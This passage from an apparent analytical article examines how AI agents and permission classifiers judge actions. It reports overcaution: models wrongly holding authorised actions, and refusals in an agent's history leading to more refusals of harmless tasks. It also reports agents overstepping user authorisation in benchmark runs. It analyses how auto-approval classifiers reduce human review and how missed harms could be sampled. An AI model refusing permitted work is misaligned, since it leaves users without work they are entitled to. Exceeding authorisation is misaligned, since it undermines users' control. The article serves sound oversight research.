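In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) found a similar imbalance when models judge a single proposed action. Their 106 workplace scenarios include the evidence needed to decide. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models wrongly held 28.1% of authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones.

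In one pair of scenarios, an agent is about to issue debt notices. In the unsafe version, it would send 12,400 notices by a method that a legal review has found unlawful, and all 30 combinations held the action. In the authorised version, it would send one notice, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the person's eligibility and the procedure, but only six of the 30 combinations let it go ahead. More reasoning did not reliably reduce wrongful holds, which fell from 80.4% to 44.6% for GPT-5.4 nano but rose from 14.3% to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

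The scores depend on the researchers' own labels. With the majority label from three other raters, wrongful holds rose to 41.1%, and the gap between the well-known incidents and their authorised counterparts shrank from about 35 percentage points to about four. The authorised cases may also have been harder. The researchers work for AgentDock, a company that plans to train models on this task.

#### Refusals that lead to more refusals

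A refusal can also affect later work in the same session. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) added examples of earlier refusals to an agent's history and then gave it ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1 8B refused none of the tasks without the examples and 14.8% with 20 examples. For Qwen3-30B, the rate rose only to 0.8%. The study did not test denials by an outside reviewer, which also stay in the agent's history. If they had the same effect, one false alarm could make an agent reluctant to continue with harmless work.

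### Harm that nobody sees

Asking fewer questions also carries a risk, because a harmful action that the classifier allows runs without anyone having read it. This now affects most users of Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had become the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

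Some questions to the user do prevent overreach. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, AuthorizationBench, in which agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Agents that asked the user first overstepped less often, but this may be because more cautious agents both ask more and overstep less.

Some customers Vorwerck interviewed keep manual review where a mistake would be serious. One engineer at Gusto, a software company, checks every call himself when he works on production systems. The engineer at Nuro goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews a code change on his behalf, and a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. This is consistent with the threshold for review, since answering a question takes the same effort in these cases but the possible loss is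 much larger.

The article also reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions contained a denial, and presents this as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing people down. But that figure doesn't show how many of the denials were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would contain a denial from false alarms alone.

A company that stops asking people to approve actions also loses the denials that could show what its classifier misses. Anthropic collected its 52 real cases of overstepping from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

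Checking a random sample of allowed actions would find very few missed harms. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 17% of those, a sample of 10,000 allowed actions contains 0.17 missed harms on average. Sampling the actions that the fast filter flagged and the second stage cleared would work better, because 10,000 of them contain about 1.3 missed harms. A person would still need about 333 hours to read them at two minutes each, so another model would have to do most of the reading.
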